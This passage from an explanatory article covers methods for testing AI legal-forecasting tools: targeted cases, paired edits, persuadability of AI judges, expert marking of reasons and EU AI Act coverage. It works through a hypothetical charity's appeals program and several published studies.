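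The adviser gets 21 right, or 35%. It seems to take some account of walking distance, but it usually follows the letter when the two conflict. This test took the lawyers about a week and gives much stronger evidence about the adviser's reasoning than the 400 new appeals did. Even if the adviser had done well, it might have been using other shortcuts that the lawyers hadn't thought of.

### Changing one fact at a time

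In a paired edit, the tester runs a case, changes one thing and runs it again. Changing a decisive fact should change the answer, and changing an irrelevant one should not. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer to test an irrelevant change, so researchers can use this check even on cases where experts disagree.

Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, used paired edits to test whether a parent's gender affected advice on Czech family law. They wrote a realistic divorce case and asked four models how the parents should share their time with the children. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. They then added one of nine problems, such as drug use or violence, to either parent. They ran each combination 20 times per model and got 2,494 usable answers.

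These are some of the results for Claude Haiku 4.5. Each figure is the average share of time the model gave to the parent with the problem:

| Problem | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence against the other parent | 27% | 68% | 29% | 30% |
| Moving the children to Prague without consent | 29% | 70% | 34% | 65% |
| Intravenous drug use | 19% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

Eve got about 41 points more than Adam in each of the first two rows, but the neutral versions show that the causes were different. Eve and Parent2 had taken parental leave and earned less, so the two parents differed in more than their names. Subtracting the gap between the unnamed parents gives a better estimate of the effect of the names:

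violence: (68 − 27) − (30 − 29) = 40 points

moving to Prague: (70 − 29) − (65 − 34) = 10 points

Most of the gap in the Prague case therefore appeared without the names. For drug use, the same calculation gives a 5-point difference against Eve. On average across the nine problems, using the names favoured Eve by about 15 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 5 points with GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and almost nothing with Llama 3.3. Parental leave may itself suggest that Parent2 is the mother, in which case these figures understate the effect of gender.

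Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary and report no significance tests. A recording error could also explain part of the largest differences. Claude's figures of 68% for a violent Eve and 30% for a violent Parent2 add up to nearly 100%, as would happen if the model had in one case listed the parents' shares in the opposite order from the one the researchers expected. The researchers generally kept only the extracted figures, not the full answers, so this would be hard to check.

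The method is still useful because an agreement score could hide this kind of bias. Czech law treats mothers and fathers alike, but courts gave mothers sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024, down from 86.6% in 2012. These decisions may partly reflect who had been looking after the children, but a model could still match many of them by favouring mothers.

### Changing the lawyer

A judge should respond to a good argument, but the result should not depend too heavily on who can afford a good advocate, so it is hard to say how much a better lawyer should change the outcome. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied this with 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty AI judges, which differed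 in model and reasoning settings, then received the facts and two opposing arguments, each written by a different model.

The researchers assigned the advocates to the sides at random, so if a judge's decisions did not depend on the advocate, each advocate would win about half the time. For any two advocates, the measure is

persuadability = difference in number of wins / (2 × number of trials)

This measure is 0 if two advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairs, it won between 63% and 91% of the time.

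A low persuadability score is not always a good sign. GPT-5 nano, with its reasoning set to the minimum, was the least persuadable judge. But it changed its decision in 58% of cases when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, and in 82% when it saw only an argument against its original decision. It was apparently hard to sway with two arguments because it could not tell which was better. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have had a more settled view, since it switched in only 7% to 11% of cases after seeing one opposing argument.

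The order of the arguments has no legal significance, so swapping it is a cleaner test than changing the advocate. The swap changed between 11% and 58% of decisions, but some of these changes would have happened anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the smaller of its two reasoning budgets, gave its usual answer 89% of the time when it repeatedly judged the same facts without arguments. Two runs on the same text would therefore differ at least 11% of the time. The swap also changed 11% of this model's decisions, so it may have had no effect. A tester should rerun some unedited cases to measure this background variation.

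Better legal content seems to have helped sway the judges, which matters when assessing whether they were swayed too easily. An advocate that had seen the arguments from the real case beat the same model without them in all eight comparisons, winning 51% to 68% of the time, although only one of the eight differences was statistically significant. Two law graduates also compared pairs of arguments and agreed on the more persuasive one in only 100 of 180 pairs, so there was no reliable standard for which side deserved to win.

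The charity can make simpler edits. Its lawyers take 100 files in which the program forecast success and change every mention of how far the claimant can walk to one kilometre. The benefit depends on this distance, so every forecast should change to "dismissed", but only 38 do, which shows that the program often fails to take the distance into account. Changing the claimant's name and gender alters six forecasts, but rerunning the same files unchanged alters four, so the test shows no clear sign of gender bias.

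Software can edit irrelevant facts in bulk, but changing a decisive fact takes an expert, who has to remove every trace of the old fact without making the file read oddly. Neither kind of edit tests whether the program would handle a fact that nobody thought to change.

### Marking the reasons

An adviser for claimants also has to explain its forecasts, so someone needs to check the explanations. *GreekBarBench* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 310 questions from Greek bar exams. In one case, a dermatologist's assistant burns a patient with acid from a mislabelled bottle. A full answer must explain that the assistant is liable for her negligence and the dermatologist for his employee's actions, and cite the right article of the civil code for each. The model also receives long chapters of legislation in which most of the articles are irrelevant.

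Answers get separate marks out of ten for the facts, the cited articles and the analysis, which helps to locate a weakness. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, scored 8.3 for facts but only 7.2 for citing the right articles. Two lawyers who marked a sample of answers agreed well with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74, compared with 0.09 among the law students who marked the freedom-of-expression answers. One likely reason is that the lawyers had a reference solution to compare the answers with.

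An AI rater marked the full test and gave the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, an average of 8.40, above the exam candidates' average of 7.78. The lawyers marked only the 2024 exam, where all five models they assessed fell below the candidates' average and the best scored 7.55. The two results are consistent because the lawyers did not mark Gemini 2.5 Flash or the runner-up, GPT-4.1. The candidates' scores also came from the official examiners, who may have used a different standard. Despite the problems with AI raters, this one is appealing because it cost less than $60 for all the models.

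A good mark in this test means a model can write a sound answer to an exam question when given the right chapters. Kapoor and colleagues point out that bar exams overemphasise knowledge of the law, which suits language models, and give too little weight to the practical skills lawyers need.

Another approach is to check each step of the argument. In *LegalReasoner*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a system on Hong Kong cases to identify the points in dispute, reason through them step by step, and correct steps that a separate model flagged as faulty. The system agreed with the courts 80% of the time, compared with 72% for an ordinary model trained on the same cases.

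This looks like evidence of better reasoning, but the court's decision helped to determine which steps counted as good. The training data scored each step for correctness, for progress towards the judgment and for "potential":

potential = continuations that reach the court's decision / all continuations tried

Only the lowest of the three scores counted. Suppose a step is legally sound, but only two of ten continuations from it reach the court's decision. Its potential would be 0.2, below the threshold of 0.5, so the system would learn to treat it as an error. A good argument for the losing side could fail this way.

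The method has some support, at least if the people who labelled the steps did not know who had won. The trained checker agreed with their labels on 86% of 160 steps, but on only 78% when the researchers left out the potential score. Another difficulty is that GPT-4 had used the court's reasoning and judgment to expand the descriptions of the facts. GPT-4 and legal experts then looked for details that revealed the outcome, but the outcome could still have influenced which facts GPT-4 added.

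To avoid this problem, the charity removes the forecast from 60 of the program's explanations and asks two welfare lawyers to mark them without knowing the results of the appeals. The lawyers check whether each explanation gets the facts right, states the right rule and applies it properly. They also record which outcome each explanation supports, so the charity can spot any that contradict the program's forecast.

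They rate 48 of the 60 as sound. The proportion is almost the same for correct forecasts (35 of 44) as for wrong ones (13 of 16). These marks show that the program can write a decent legal argument, but not that the argument determined its forecast. The edited files suggest that it often didn't. When the program still forecast success for people who could walk a kilometre, most of its explanations left out the distance. Expert marking is the most expensive of the tests, and without the edited files it would have given the charity too favourable an impression.

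### Sorting files and advising claimants

Here are the charity's main results next to those of a program that looks only for a specialist's letter:

| Test | Adviser | Letter alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clean closed files | 74% correct | 71% correct |
| New appeals | 73% correct | 70% correct |
| Cases where the letter and the rule conflict | 35% correct | 0% correct |
| Walking distance changed to one kilometre | 38% changed as they should | 0% changed |

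To sort appeals, the charity mainly needs the program to rank the promising ones first. Of the 400 new appeals, 160 succeeded, so 100 files chosen at random would contain about 40 successful ones. The 100 that the program ranked highest contained 75. Choosing 100 at random from the files with a specialist's letter would have given about 63.

The program is therefore useful for sorting, as long as caseworkers still read every file before its deadline. A mistake then makes a claimant wait somewhat longer. But the people at the back of the queue will often be those who couldn't get a specialist's letter, and they may need the most help. The charity should regularly check a random sample of the lowest-ranked files.

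The same program is unsuitable for advising claimants. It forecast "dismissed" in 260 of the new appeals, and 64 of those succeeded. If those 260 claimants had given up, 64 of the 160 successful claimants, or 40%, would have lost a benefit they were entitled to. The program might also lead people to get a specialist's letter when they need evidence of how far they can walk. Before using it for advice, the charity would need to see much better results on the conflicting cases and the edited files, not just a higher overall score.

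### Medvedeva and McBride's recommendations

The difference between these two uses is central to Medvedeva and McBride's checklist for developers. They recommend first establishing who will use the system, for what purpose and at what stage of a case, then checking that the test data match what that person will have at that stage. A law firm might have its own written submissions. Someone thinking of applying to the European Court of Human Rights might have only their own account and the rulings of national courts, often in another language.

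The developer should also decide whether the system has to explain its forecasts. Medvedeva and McBride consider legal explanations essential for people without a lawyer but only desirable for lawyers, who should give clients reasons of their own. By this standard, explanations would be essential for the charity's claimants but optional for its caseworkers. The explanations should be grounded in law, concern future judgments and have been evaluated for soundness. In 2023, Medvedeva and McBride knew of no system that met all three conditions.

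Developers should report possible harms as well as benefits, including effects on the legal system. For example, if judges began to follow forecasts based on past decisions, the law might stop developing. Medvedeva and McBride think judges should not use such systems even to check a decision they have already drafted.

Applying the checklist would have immediately exposed the problem with the 88% figure, because the company tested its program on text that claimants don't have. It might not have exposed the program's reliance on the specialist's letter. Medvedeva and McBride call for "suitable methods" of evaluating explanations but don't specify any, and their checklist doesn't include targeted cases or paired edits.

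### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties, short of a ban, on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a case. Recital 61 explains this choice by citing the risks of bias, errors and opacity.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of high-risk AI systems, such as programs that draft judgments or suggest how precedents apply to a case. A program that only sorts incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance, can qualify for an exemption. It loses the exemption if it also recommends whether a claim is admissible on more than technical grounds, even if court staff review the recommendation. A chatbot on a court's website that explains deadlines and documents is not high-risk. The European Commission's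 classification guidelines were still in draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, so some of these classifications may change.

The duties for high-risk systems include accuracy and human oversight. They were due to apply to this category from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, as National Law Review reports. A court that buys a system before then can't rely on these duties for the evidence it needs.

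An accuracy requirement might not produce evidence about reasoning either. Someone could truthfully report that the charity's program was 73% accurate on new appeals without anyone finding out about the specialist's letter. Human oversight would help only if the person in charge could tell when a forecast was wrong, but the program's explanations were equally convincing whether the forecast was right or wrong. The Service Desk's examples depend on what a system is for and how much it could influence a decision, not on any evidence that it reasons soundly. A court that wants such evidence should therefore ask the developer for results on targeted cases and paired edits before signing a contract.

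The charity's plans fall outside this category because it would not use the program on behalf of a court or to resolve disputes. This includes the plan to advise claimants, for which the program did worst in the tests.
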